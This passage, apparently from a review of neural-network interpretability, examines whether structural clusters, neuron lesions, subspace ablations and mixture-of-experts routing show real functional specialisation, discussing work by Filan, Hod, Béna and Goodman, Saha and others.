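Filan and colleagues suspected that groups form because different parts of a network compute different things independently. To test this, they squeezed two digits side by side into one image. In one version, the network had to give the last digit of their sum, so having separate parts read each half would help. In the other, both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it. After pruning, the average gap between trained and shuffled networks was 0.72 for the addition task and 0.11 for the naming task, as the hypothesis predicted. With images of clothing instead of digits, the gaps were much closer, at 0.41 and 0.35, and the networks with matching halves had the lower n-cut.

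A second prediction failed. If groups form because different parts process different kinds of input, a network trained on a mixture of digits and images of vertical lines should have a lower n-cut than a network trained on either alone. The n-cuts for the mixtures fell between those for digits and those for lines.

Networks trained on noise give the most awkward result for the hypothesis. Filan and colleagues generated 3,000 images of random pixels and gave them random labels. Ten networks trained without dropout memorised every label, and each had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies. Their average n-cut after pruning was 8.75, about the same as for networks trained on digits. With 60,000 random images, too many for the networks to memorise, no network had a lower n-cut than all its shuffled copies. So the arrangement seems to come from learning, and not just from running the training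 algorithm. But the random labels follow no rule that a network could break into sub-tasks. A group might still matter more for some of the memorised images than for others, though its job would be hard to predict.

Researchers can also produce groups deliberately. Before training, Filan and colleagues gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags at random, then weakened the weights between neurons with different tags and strengthened those between neurons with the same tag. After training on digits and pruning, the average n-cut was 5.75, compared with 9.20 for the shuffled copies, and the networks were as accurate as usual. These groups were much tighter than any in the table, but they began as a random assignment unrelated to the digits. They may or may not have taken on separate jobs during training, which the n-cut does not measure.

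### Lesioning the groups

The 2020 version made a first attempt to test whether the groups matter. The researchers divided one network, trained on images of clothing, into ten groups. Since a group could extend over several layers, they lesioned only the neurons it had in one layer at a time. They counted such a piece as important if it contained at least 5% of the layer's neurons and lesioning it lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and by more than lesioning any of 100 random sets of the same size from the same layer. Some pieces met these criteria, but this shows only that they matter to the overall task. The researchers wrote that they had almost no understanding of what any particular group did.

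Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) extended this in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*. They tested whether each piece of a group was important to the network's accuracy and whether it was "coherent", meaning that its neurons deal with the same thing. For each test, they compared the piece with 19 random sets of neurons of the same size from the same layer. They did this in several networks, forming groups either from the weights or from correlations between the neurons' activities.

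They lesioned the pieces and found more important ones than chance would produce. They combined the rankings of all the pieces in a network into a statistic that should be about 0.98 if the pieces are no different from random sets. For pieces grouped by weights across the whole network, it was 2.13 in a network trained on digits and 2.54 in VGG-16, a large network trained on ImageNet. In a smaller VGG network trained on ten classes of photographs, the statistic was 1.50, but removing a piece did less damage on average than removing a random set, because the clustering had produced a few unusually important pieces and many unimportant ones.

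Measuring how important a group is doesn't compare its effects on different tasks, so it can't show whether the group is specialised. Hod and colleagues therefore measured the loss of accuracy separately for each class of image and subtracted the smallest loss from the largest. If a group served only the digit 7, removing it should greatly lower accuracy on 7s and barely affect the other digits, so the difference would be large.

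The pieces did badly on this causal test. In all 20 combinations of network and clustering method, their average range was narrower than that of random sets. Less damage from the lesions does not fully explain this, because in the digit network, removing a piece of a weight-based group did more damage than removing a random set, but the damage was spread more evenly over the ten digits. The smaller VGG network was a partial exception. Its average range was also narrow, but more of its weight-based pieces had unusually wide ranges than expected by chance.

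However, a piece may do a job that is useful for many classes, such as detecting curves. To look for such jobs, Hod and colleagues used feature visualisation. They adjusted an image's pixels to maximise activity across all the neurons in a piece, and recorded the activity the best image produced. This is a functional test because it leaves the network unchanged. If one image can strongly excite a whole piece, the piece's neurons probably respond to related features.

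By this measure the pieces usually do better than random sets, and Hod and colleagues conclude that the groups carry out coherent sub-tasks that are not specific to a class. The evidence is weaker for groups found from the wiring. When the groups were based on weights across the whole network, the advantage was only about 10% in the two ImageNet networks tested, and in the smaller VGG network the average piece did worse than random sets. The largest advantages came from groups based on correlated activity. The researchers chose those neurons because they tend to be active together, so it's not surprising that one image can excite them together.

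Hod and colleagues recommend using the method to find groups of neurons that deserve a closer look. It isn't designed to identify a group's sub-task, and they acknowledge that importance and coherence may be poor proxies for specialisation that a person could understand.

### Two sub-networks and one shared bit

In these networks, nobody knew in advance what jobs the groups should have. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, avoided this problem by building the groups themselves. They gave two sub-networks a task that could be divided between specialists, and varied the number of connections between the sub-networks.

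Each sub-network had 100 neurons, all connected to one another, and received an image of its own digit. If the two digits were both odd or both even, the correct answer was, say, the first digit. Otherwise it was the second. With 3 and 7, for example, the answer would be 3, while with 3 and 8 it would be 8. Each sub-network produced an answer, and the more confident answer became the output.

To apply the rule, a sub-network needs only one bit of information about the other digit, which is whether it is odd or even. In the ideal division of labour, each sub-network therefore reads its own digit and sends the other sub-network a single bit.

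Béna and Goodman controlled the fraction *p* of possible connections between the sub-networks, using the same fraction in each direction. They measured structural modularity with Q, the share of connections that lie within groups minus the share expected under random rewiring that preserves each neuron's number of connections.

With N neurons in each sub-network, there are 2N² connections within the groups and 2*p*N² between them, so the share within groups is 1/(1 + *p*). The two groups are the same size and their neurons have about the same number of connections, so random rewiring would put half of the connections within groups. This gives:

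Q = 1/(1 + *p*) − 1/2 = (1/2)(1 − *p*)/(1 + *p*)

Q is 0 when the network is fully connected and 1/2 when there are no connections between the two sides. The table gives the formula's values for sub-networks of 100 neurons.

| *p* | Connections in each direction | Average number reaching each neuron from the other side | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 1,800 | 18 | 0.35 |
| 0.11 | 1,100 | 11 | 0.40 |
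| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.49 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.4999 |

A Q of 0.35 is 70% of the maximum, but it still leaves 1,800 connections in each direction to carry a one-bit message. Cutting the connections in each direction from 100 to 1 affects the sub-networks much more, yet it raises Q by only about 0.01.

### Three ways to measure specialisation

Béna and Goodman used three measures in their preprint. For the first, they added a bottleneck of five neurons between each sub-network and its output. After training on the main task, they froze everything except the connections from the bottleneck to the output, and retrained those to identify either the sub-network's own digit or the other one. This is a representational test because the retrained connections are a probe. The bottleneck is necessary because the full activity of a sub-network contains so much information about the image that a retrained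 output could identify the digit even if the recurrent weights were random.

The weight mask is a causal test. It resembles the masks in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, but keeps a fixed 5% of the trained weights, chosen so that the network can best identify one digit using only those weights. Béna and Goodman then calculated the proportion of the kept weights in each sub-network. If the sub-networks specialise, the weights kept for the first digit should be in the first sub-network. This kind of search can find a working set of weights even in a random network, so they checked that the masks worked substantially better on trained networks.

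The correlation measure uses pairs of inputs in which one digit stays the same and the other changes. If a sub-network's pattern of activity hardly changes when the other sub-network's digit does, the sub-network mainly represents its own digit. This is another representational test, since it compares patterns of activity without changing the network.

They put all three on a common scale. If M(own) is a sub-network's score for its own digit and M(other) is its score for the other digit, specialisation is:

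[M(own) − M(other)] / [M(own) + M(other)]

A sub-network that named its own digit 90% of the time and the other digit 30% of the time would score 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. One that named both digits equally often would score 0, whether it was good or bad at the task. Béna and Goodman checked the raw scores to make sure this ambiguity did not affect their results.

At Q = 0.35 there was little or no specialisation on any of the measures. On the bottleneck and correlation measures, it began to rise only once Q passed 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the possible connections remained. On the weight mask measure, it rose gradually from the start, but not substantially until Q was around 0.4. Specialisation therefore rose with Q on every measure, which is some reason to think that the measures reflect a real property of the networks, but the rise began at different values of Q.

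### What the 2025 version changed

In the version published in *Nature Communications* in 2025, Béna and Goodman used smaller modules and explored more designs. Each module in the main experiment had 25 neurons, enough to do the task without much spare capacity. They also replaced the weight mask with an ablation test. They trained one output network to name the digits from the activity of both modules, then removed one module and measured how much worse the output network did.

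Both versions report the same main finding, that specialisation was weak even when Q was above 0.4 and all three measures rose sharply only near the maximum. The preprint presented extreme sparsity as what produces specialisation, while the 2025 version treats it as one of several interacting conditions.

One condition for specialisation is separable inputs. Specialisation disappeared as the researchers made the two digits more likely to match, and it was stronger when one module received digits and the other received letters. The measure may partly explain the effect of matching digits, though. If the digits usually match, a probe can predict the other module's digit from this module's own digit, even if the modules never communicate. Lee and colleagues' neuron for doctors has the same problem.

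Limited resources also encourage specialisation, but which resource matters depends on the design. When each module receives only its own digit, it can get information about the other digit only through the connections between the modules, so the number of those connections matters most. When both modules receive both digits, the number of neurons in each module matters more, and the modules begin to specialise once each is too small to identify both digits alone. Specialisation is still weaker in this design than when each module has its own input.

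Two networks with the same Q can therefore differ in specialisation because their inputs or outputs differ. For example, when each module produces its own answer, one module often ends up making all the decisions. That module then needs information about both digits, so it scores as less specialised. Béna and Goodman note in a later draft that deciding and providing context are arguably separate jobs too, though not the ones they were measuring.

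Specialisation can even change while the wiring, and therefore Q, stays the same. In experiments on timing, modules were most specialised before they began to communicate, and in densely connected networks specialisation collapsed as soon as they did. When one module was still receiving pure noise and the other had already received a digit, the first began to carry information about that digit.

These results come from very small networks on artificial tasks, and specialisation may have required such extreme sparsity partly because the modules needed to share only one bit. Béna and Goodman suggest varying how much the modules need to communicate to see whether the threshold moves. Their result still refutes the general claim that a high Q guarantees separate jobs, since one clear counterexample is enough. It is much weaker evidence of how often the claim fails in larger networks.

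### Groups by input and groups by output

So far the groups have come from the wiring or from a designer. Lange and colleagues instead grouped neurons that do similar things, and found two very different kinds of similarity. Two neurons have upstream similarity if the same inputs affect them, and downstream similarity if they affect the same outputs. For example, two neurons that both respond to a loop at the top of a digit would be similar upstream but not downstream if one mainly affects the network's score for 8 and the other its score for 9.

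Lange and colleagues trained 270 small networks on MNIST, each with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. For each pair of neurons in a layer, they measured upstream similarity by how strongly the neurons' activities varied together and how similarly the neurons reacted to small changes in the input. They measured downstream similarity by how small changes in the two neurons' activities affected the network's outputs or its error. The downstream measures are closer to a causal test, but they estimate the effects of tiny changes, not of removing a neuron.

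They then used each measure to divide the layer into groups, searching for the grouping with the highest Q. Here Q is calculated from the similarities between neurons, not from their connections. The upstream measures gave largely the same groups as one another, and so did the downstream measures, but the upstream groups had little in common with the downstream groups.

Training only slightly reduced this disagreement. Much of the agreement among the downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so even well-defined groups of this kind need not result from learning, but the upstream measures agreed with one another only after training. It is unclear whether recognising MNIST digits has a natural modular solution, and the two kinds of group might be more similar on a task with obvious sub-tasks.

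The edges in Filan and colleagues' graph have no direction, so a neuron can join a group because of its incoming weights, its outgoing weights or both. This makes groups in the wiring harder to interpret, because the neurons in a group need not respond to the same things or have the same effects.

### What the wiring alone supports

If a trained network has a lower n-cut than its shuffled copies, its strong connections fall into groups more than the sizes of its weights alone would predict. This result supplies the part S and the baseline N in the form of claim set out earlier, but not task A or task B. The groups are therefore candidates for an ablation test, and Hod and colleagues' results suggest that a few of them will be worth testing.

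Wiring is better evidence of what a part cannot do than of what it does. If there is no path from the first digit to a neuron, the neuron can't respond to that digit, and no experiment on its activity is needed to show this. In Béna and Goodman's design with separate inputs, removing every connection between the modules would guarantee that neither had access to the other's image. But a single remaining connection is enough to lose that guarantee, and in Filan and colleagues' pruned dropout networks, about 70% of the average group's edge strength was in connections to other groups.

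Failing to find groups in the wiring is weak evidence that a network has no modules. A module that is a subspace need not appear as a cluster of neurons in the graph. Specialisation can also appear in the neurons' activity before the wiring separates, so a structural test early in training could miss it. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization in Recurrent* trained networks to reduce the information shared between two groups of neurons, and the groups became specialised in their activity before their connections separated.

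## Recurrent networks whose neurons look unspecialised

A functional test that examines one neuron at a time can miss a module that is a subspace as easily as a structural test can. Three groups have studied this problem in very similar recurrent networks. In 2019, Yang and colleagues found specialised neurons in some of these networks but not in others. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, argued that the networks without specialised neurons have a similar organisation, which single neurons don't reveal. Saha and colleagues then used ablation to look for this organisation.

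### Twenty tasks and the choice of activation function

Yang and colleagues trained networks of 256 recurrent neurons on 20 tasks, most of them common in experiments on monkeys. In a typical task, the network receives one or more stimuli, each with a direction on a circle, and has to respond in the correct direction. In the Anti task, the correct direction is opposite to the stimulus. In DM1, two stimuli appear together and the correct direction is that of the stronger one. A separate input indicates which task the network should do.

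For each neuron, they measured how much its activity varied across the different stimuli in a task. A neuron with the same activity for every stimulus has a variance of zero and carries no information about the stimulus. To compare two tasks, they calculated the fractional task variance:

FTV = [Var(A) − Var(B)] / [Var(A) + Var(B)]

A neuron with a variance of 0.9 in Anti and 0.1 in DM1 scores 0.8. A neuron that varies only in Anti scores 1, one that varies only in DM1 scores −1, and one that varies equally in both scores 0. This functional test measures how selectively a neuron responds.

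In their standard networks, the scores for Anti and DM1 formed two peaks, near 1 and −1, with few neurons in between. Across all 20 tasks, the neurons fell into about 15 clusters, each active in its own subset of tasks. The causal test supported this grouping. According to Driscoll and colleagues' summary, silencing one cluster harmed the tasks that needed a particular computation and left other tasks unaffected.

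Yang and colleagues then trained 256 networks with different designs. The number of clusters depended mainly on the neurons' activation function, which is nonlinear. The standard networks used softplus, ln(1 + eˣ), which is always positive and has no upper limit. Over 80% of the networks with softplus or a similar function had more than five clusters. Tanh keeps activity between −1 and 1. About 80% of the networks with tanh, or with a version that replaces negative values with zero, had two clusters, the fewest the clustering algorithm could return. In tanh networks, most neurons varied about equally in both tasks of a pair.

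Yang and colleagues had no explanation for the difference, but they pointed out that linearly mixing the activities of neurons in a clustered network would make its clusters undetectable in measurements of single neurons. For networks without clusters, they suggested studying the joint activity of all the neurons instead.

### Shared subtasks and positive activity

Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on 15 of these tasks, with simpler inputs, and divided each task into periods, such as stimulus, memory and response. They looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. For example, a ring of fixed points, one for each direction, lets a network store a direction after the stimulus disappears. The same ring served several tasks that required this kind of memory. Driscoll and colleagues call such a reusable piece of the network's dynamics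 a dynamical motif.

A module might serve a subtask rather than a whole task. In a softplus network with 128 neurons, lesioning a group of neurons that was active during delayed responses reduced performance only on tasks with a delayed response, and barely affected the earlier part of those tasks, when the stimulus was present. The group served a subtask, but a researcher who tested only one of these tasks could mistake it for a module for the whole task, much as Jonas and Kording could have mistaken a transistor in an adding circuit for a Donkey Kong transistor.

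The motifs also helped networks learn new tasks. Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on one task that required responding in the opposite direction and another that required remembering a direction. They then froze the recurrent weights and trained only the input that indicates a new task combining both requirements. These networks learned the new task about as quickly and as well as networks first trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had not been trained to respond in the opposite direction learned it slowly or not at all.

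Driscoll and colleagues also suggest an explanation for the effect of the activation function. They think motifs that could interfere with each other end up in perpendicular subspaces. Two patterns of activity are perpendicular if the products of their matching entries add up to zero. If activity can't be negative, neither can these products, so no neuron can be active in both of two perpendicular patterns. In a tanh network, where activity can be negative, the patterns (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular even though both neurons are active in each.

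If the explanation is right, the version of tanh without negative values should produce specialised neurons. It did in Driscoll and colleagues' networks, in the sense that most neurons varied little in most task periods, but in Yang and colleagues' networks it mostly produced two clusters. The results may differ because the two groups used different measures and penalised high activity differently, but positive activity alone doesn't seem to be enough to produce specialised neurons.

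According to Driscoll and colleagues, tanh networks do contain clusters, but these are not aligned with single neurons. Their evidence is indirect. In each network, they measured how similarly the neurons varied in each pair of task periods. Periods that resembled each other in softplus networks also tended to resemble each other in trained tanh networks, and less so in untrained ones. This suggests that tanh networks learn to group the same computations together as softplus networks do. It doesn't show that one group can fail while another keeps working. The lesions they describe in detail were in the softplus network, where the groups consist of neurons.

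### Removing a neuron and removing a direction

Lesioning single neurons could miss a module, as a pair of neurons like the one in the first section's toy example shows. Suppose task A depends on the sum of their activities, h₁ + h₂, and task B on the difference, h₁ − h₂. With h₁ = 4 and h₂ = 2, task A receives 6 and task B receives 2.

| Ablation | Remaining activity (h₁, h₂) | Task A receives h₁ + h₂ | Task B receives h₁ − h₂ |
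|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) | 6 | 2 |
| Neuron 1 | (0, 2) | 2 | −2 |
| Neuron 2 | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Direction (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 2 |
| Direction (1, −1) | (3, 3) | 6 | 0 |

Removing either neuron gives both tasks the wrong value. Removing the direction (1, 1) means subtracting the part of the activity that the two neurons share, here (3, 3). This erases the value for task A and leaves the value for task B unchanged. Removing the other direction does the reverse. The two directions therefore show a perfect double dissociation, even though neither neuron is specialised.

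Saha and colleagues search for such directions with a matrix Q, which converts a layer's activity **h** into new coordinates, **z** = Q**h**. They divide the coordinates into a block for task A, a block for task B and a residual block for everything else. To ablate a block, they set its coordinates to zero and convert the result back into neural activity with the inverse of Q.

Saha and colleagues use three kinds of matrix, each more flexible than the last. A permutation only reorders the neurons, which amounts to choosing which neurons go into each block. An orthogonal matrix can also rotate the activity (by 45 degrees in the example above), but it preserves lengths and angles. An invertible linear map can also stretch and shear the activity, so the directions for the two tasks need not be perpendicular. They limit this map's condition number, which is the largest factor by which it stretches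 any direction divided by the smallest, and is 1 for a rotation.

In the recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained Q together with two linear readouts. One readout had to produce the correct answers to task A from the first block alone, and the other the answers to task B from the second. This objective rewards a block for containing its own task's information, but not for leaving out the other task's. To select for separation, they estimated how well the current blocks dissociated the tasks every 100 rounds of training, and at the end they kept the version with the best estimate.

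### The double dissociation index

Saha and colleagues summarise the ablations with a double dissociation index, or DDI:

DDI = max(min(Δ₁ˢᵉˡ, Δ₂ˢᵉˡ) − max(Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ, Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ), 0)

Δ₁ˢᵉˡ and Δ₂ˢᵉˡ are the accuracy losses that each ablation is meant to cause, and Δ₁ᶜᵒˡ and Δ₂ᶜᵒˡ are the off-target losses. The index is the smaller intended loss minus the larger off-target loss, or zero if the difference is negative. Because of this floor, the index is zero both when the two ablations harm both tasks equally and when they mostly harm the wrong task.

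They trained networks on 11 of Yang and colleagues' tasks, including Anti and DM1. In tanh networks, only 30% of the neurons varied at least three times as much in one of these two tasks as in the other. The figure given earlier for softplus networks was 74%. The table shows the DDI for this pair of tasks.

| How the blocks were chosen | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with the highest and lowest FTV | 0.59 | 0.00 |
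| Trained permutation of neurons | between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Orthogonal matrix | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Even a search for better neurons reached an index of only 0.08, which rules out the simplest explanation for the 0.00, that FTV had picked the wrong neurons. A rotation reached 0.47. The intact networks were right at least 95% of the time, and a response in a random direction would be right a fifth of the time, so the index would be at least 0.75 if each ablation reduced its own task to guessing and spared the other. The dissociation at 0.47 is therefore substantial but incomplete.

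Saha and colleagues also trained ten tanh networks on a task in which each stimulus has a motion and a colour, and a context signal indicates which one to judge. Before ablation, average accuracy was 87.2% on both. Ablating the motion block reduced it to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour, while ablating the colour block reduced it to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. The intended losses were therefore 36.4 and 31.4 points and the off-target losses 3.6 and 2.6, which gives an index of 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. This is lower than the result for Anti and DM1, but this task has only two possible answers, so a network reduced to guessing would still be right about half the time, which limits the index to about 0.37.

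In this task, only the invertible map worked. Permutations and rotations gave indices near zero, whether each block had 2 dimensions or 50. Ablating the residual block lowered accuracy on both judgements by about 15 points, so the motion and colour blocks depend on something they share.

The same networks carry information they don't need. Saha and colleagues used regression to find the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion, and another for colour. Each direction accounted for over three quarters of the variance in the quantity it predicted. Removing either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

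### A search that can hardly fail

The invertible map is so flexible that passing the test may reveal little about the network. Suppose task A depends on h₁ and task B on h₁ + h₂. Their directions are 45 degrees apart, so removing the first neuron's activity harms both tasks. An invertible map can use h₁ as one coordinate and h₁ + h₂ as the other. If the activity is (4, 2), the coordinates are 4 and 6. Setting the first coordinate to zero and converting back gives an activity of (0, 6), so task A receives 0 while task B still receives 6.

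The "ablation" has tripled the second neuron's activity, which compensates for the loss of the first. Ablation after a rotation cannot do this, because it removes only the activity along the chosen directions.

The same trick works in any number of dimensions. Let task A depend on **w**ₐ·**h** and task B on **w**ᵦ·**h**, where neither set of weights is a multiple of the other. If these weights are the first two rows of Q, and the other rows are chosen so that Q has an inverse, setting the first coordinate to zero erases the value for task A and preserves the value for task B exactly. This works whatever the network's internal organisation, even if it has none. If the test consisted of ablating a layer just before two linear readouts, a good enough search would almost certainly find a double dissociation.

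If the map's condition number is limited, separation can fail again, because readouts at a smaller angle need more stretching to separate. For two readouts at an angle θ, the map needs a condition number of at least cot(θ/2). This is 1 at 90 degrees, 2.4 at 45 degrees, 11 at 10 degrees and 115 at 1 degree. A limit of 10 would therefore exclude readouts less than about 11 degrees apart. But in a network with 256 neurons, two directions picked at random are usually within a few degrees of perpendicular, so even a strict limit excludes very few such pairs. The limit was also not always strict. When Saha and colleagues varied the sizes of the blocks in an image model, some maps had condition numbers of around 10,000, enough to separate readouts about a hundredth of a degree apart.

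Ablating at every time step is a much better safeguard. With one block set to zero throughout the trial, the remaining activity has to support the other task as it passes through the weights and the activation function at each step. A map that separates the answers only at the end could easily disrupt the computation that produces them. Anti and DM1 also use the same output neurons, so the map can't pass the test merely by separating two sets of output weights.

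The test failed to find a dissociation in two other pairs of tasks. One pair was DM1 and a version with a delay between the two stimuli, which needs memory as well as the same comparison. The other was DM1 and a version in which the network has to ignore a second set of stimuli. In softplus networks, the highest DDI that the invertible map reached in any setting Saha and colleagues tried was 0.052 for the first pair and 0.048 for the second. In tanh networks, the values were 0.000 and 0.002. These pairs are good negative controls because their tasks share a computation by design.

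The scores of 0.70 and 0.47 for Anti and DM1 were also the best of all these settings, so they probably overestimate a typical result somewhat. The failing pairs had the same advantage, so it doesn't explain why Anti and DM1 did better. Saha and colleagues measured accuracy on 500 new trials per task. This guards against blocks that fit only the training trials, but not against the trick with the second neuron, because that works on every trial.

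### Random maps and shuffled targets

Saha and colleagues ran two further controls on the ten networks that judged motion and colour. For each network, they made 100 random maps that stretched by the same amounts as the trained map but in random directions. These random maps had an average DDI of 0.0009, compared with 0.261 for the trained maps. For the second control, they trained five new maps per network after shuffling the correct answers, and these had an average DDI of 0.010. No random or retrained map matched the original map for its network.

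The random maps show that stretching alone doesn't produce a dissociation, but nobody had searched among them for one that worked well. The shuffled answers are a fairer comparison because they include the search, but they have no relationship to the activity, so the search has no readouts to separate. Neither control rules out the possibility that, because motion and colour are both inputs, a network that had learned nothing useful might still carry real information about them in separable form.

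A network with random, frozen recurrent weights and trained outputs would address this, if it could do the task well enough for an ablation to harm it. Saha and colleagues don't report this control or any other that uses an untrained network. They also don't report random maps or shuffled answers for Anti and DM1. Their best-known comparison therefore has a part, two tasks and a measure, but lacks its own null baseline, which the form of claim set out earlier also includes.

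The orthogonal result of 0.37 for Anti and DM1 in tanh networks is more convincing than the higher linear result of 0.47, because a rotation can't boost other activity to compensate for what it removes. The 0.08 from the best permutation is a useful comparison. The motion and colour result depends entirely on the invertible map, but it has better controls.

Researchers can also compare subspaces without searching for separation. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* does this with 20 networks, each trained on five kinds of choice. While the networks received the task cue, the subspaces for four of the tasks largely overlapped. The subspace for the fifth, which presented its options in sequence and so required memory, was nearly perpendicular to them. The method could have found either overlap or separation in every case. However, because the test is representational, it doesn't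 show whether damage to one subspace would spare the tasks that use the other.

### Effects through a dormant direction

An intervention can have a real effect on a network's behaviour and still give the wrong idea of how the network normally works. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), by Makelov and colleagues, describes this "interpretability illusion" in a method called subspace activation patching. Researchers record a network's activity on one input, then run the network on a second input. During the second run, they replace the activity within one subspace with the recorded values and leave the perpendicular part unchanged. Even if the output changes to suit the first input, the subspace may not carry the relevant information when the network runs normally.

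In a hypothetical network, one neuron is 1 for a plural noun and −1 for a singular one, but nothing later in the network uses it. Another neuron affects the output but is 0 for every noun. Neither neuron helps the network process plurals, and patching either one alone does not change the output.

Patching the diagonal direction (1, 1) instead gives the singular noun the plural noun's value along that diagonal. The plural noun has the activity (1, 0) and the singular noun (−1, 0), so the patch changes the singular noun's activity to (0, 1). This activates the second neuron, which changes the output. The patch uses information from a neuron that has no effect to switch on a neuron that normally carries no information about nouns. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* finds that the problem also affects subspaces with more than one dimension.

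Ablation can produce the same effect. Setting the diagonal to zero changes the singular noun's activity from (−1, 0) to (−0.5, 0.5) and the plural noun's from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5), so the second neuron again affects the output, which it normally doesn't. Invertible maps are even more prone to this than rotations, because they can read a quantity from one set of neurons and make the correction in another, whereas a rotation reads and removes activity along the same directions. A training objective that rewards only readable information, like Saha and colleagues', could therefore favour blocks that read from neurons the network doesn't use.

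Wu and colleagues dispute the charge of illusion in a published reply. How much the problem matters depends on the claim. Researchers who want a direction that lets them control the output can use the diagonal, because its effect is real. But the claim that the network uses the diagonal to process plurals is false, because the second neuron never varies with the noun until someone intervenes. Claims of modularity are usually about what the network uses. Researchers can check such a claim by looking for a part of the subspace that both varies during normal processing and affects the output when they change it alone. The diagonal fails this check because its first neuron doesn't affect the output when changed alone and its second doesn't vary during normal processing.

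### Retrieval in vision and language models

Saha and colleagues extend their claim to large image and language models, but the evidence there is representational, because it comes from the nearest-neighbour test described earlier. The experiments on these models don't measure how ablation affects behaviour, although the paper's abstract describes content and style in images, and meaning and grammar in sentences, as dissociating "under subspace ablation".

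To train the maps for images, the researchers redrew 800 photographs in each of 800 artistic styles. The objective pulled together the content-block representations of the same scene in different styles, and the style-block representations of different scenes in the same style. The researchers tested the maps on 100 new scenes and 100 new styles.

In the image model Swin-Base, with the invertible map, an image's neighbours in the style block were 16 times as likely to share its style as its neighbours in the content block were. Its neighbours in the content block were 5 times as likely to share its content as those in the style block. The ratios were 7.2 and 2.6 with a rotation, and 1.1 and 1.0 with a permutation, where 1 means no separation. Content and style are therefore encoded in different subspaces, but those subspaces don't correspond to separate sets of neurons.

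This test is fairly demanding as a test of information, because it can also give negative results. In ResNet-50, another image model, both ratios stayed below 1.2 even with the invertible map. When the researchers shuffled the labels for Swin-Base, the ratios fell to about 1. They also tried to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's category. The method found no double dissociation, as expected, because the content determines the category.

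Human brain recordings provide some independent support, since they weren't used to train the maps. The style block better predicted activity in early visual areas, which process features such as texture, and the content block better predicted activity in areas involved in recognising objects. But a subspace could match brain activity well without affecting what the image model does.

The language results are similar. In GPT-2 XL, a permutation of neurons did not separate grammar from meaning, while the invertible map separated them strongly. But Saha and colleagues acknowledge that sentences with the same meaning often share words, so the "meaning" block may partly track vocabulary. Testing paraphrases that share no important words would help to distinguish meaning from vocabulary.

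As a next step, Saha and colleagues suggest removing the content subspace from an image model and checking whether the model gets worse at recognising objects but can still judge textures. The choice of layer would matter a great deal. Their retrieval tests mostly used the penultimate layer, which may be followed only by a linear readout. An invertible map could let a model with no modules pass an ablation test there, through the trick described above. Ablating an earlier layer, or allowing only a rotation, would test the claim more strictly.

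## Expert selection and expert importance in mixture-of-experts models

Researchers already have candidate modules in a mixture-of-experts model, because its designers divided part of each layer into experts before training. The router's choices are also easy to record, but an expert that the router often selects for legal texts isn't necessarily important for processing them. Several papers from 2026 are relevant to whether selection indicates importance, and their findings seem to conflict on whether experts specialise at all.

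### How a router chooses experts

A large language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and passes this hidden state through a stack of layers. In each layer, one component brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes the result. Both add their outputs to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so most of the hidden state remains even if one component contributes nothing.

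A mixture-of-experts layer replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, the experts. The router stores a row of weights for each expert, and multiplies the hidden state **h** by each row to give expert *i* a score, sᵢ. It then converts the scores into positive routing weights that add up to 1:

gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + … + exp(s_N)]

The router selects the *k* experts with the largest weights. Only these experts run, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by that expert's routing weight. For example, if four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1, their weights are 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. With *k* = 2, the layer outputs 0.61 times the first expert's output plus 0.22 times the second's. Some models rescale the selected weights so that they add up to 1. Some also have shared experts that process every token.

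Without intervention, a router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, so the others learn little. Developers therefore usually train the model with a load-balancing penalty for uneven use.

OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model that most of these papers study, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and selects 8 per token, so the average expert receives 12.5% of tokens. If one expert received 40% of the tokens in legal documents and 5% of the tokens in everything else, many people would call it a legal expert. This is a reasonable functional test because it compares how often one part is used on two kinds of text, with a baseline. But the expert might add almost nothing to the hidden state, or the seven experts selected alongside it might perform the same function. The router might also be responding to something merely common in legal documents, such as numbered clauses.

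### Sixty tests of four statistics

Engineers who want a smaller model often rank its experts by a statistic, such as how often the router selects them, and remove the lowest-ranked. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, tested whether such rankings predict the effect of removing an expert. They used four statistics: how often the router selects an expert, its average routing weight when selected, the size of its activations, and how much they vary.

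They tested 60 combinations of statistic, layer and model, using five layers in each of three models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite). For each combination, they took 200 token positions in Wikipedia text. At each position, they ranked the active experts by the statistic, replaced the highest-ranked expert's output with zero, and measured the rise in the model's loss. They then repeated the measurement, zeroing only the lowest-ranked active expert. The loss, measured in nats, is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If *p* falls from 50% to 40%, the loss rises by 0.22 nats.

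If a statistic predicts importance, removing the highest-ranked expert should usually do more harm than removing the lowest-ranked one. Engmann and colleagues summarised each combination by Cohen's *d*, the average difference in harm divided by the standard deviation of the differences. They counted a result only if it passed a t-test at *p* < 0.0025, a threshold corrected for the 20 tests in each model, and a Wilcoxon test agreed. The Wilcoxon test uses the ranks of the differences, so a few very large ones can't dominate the result.

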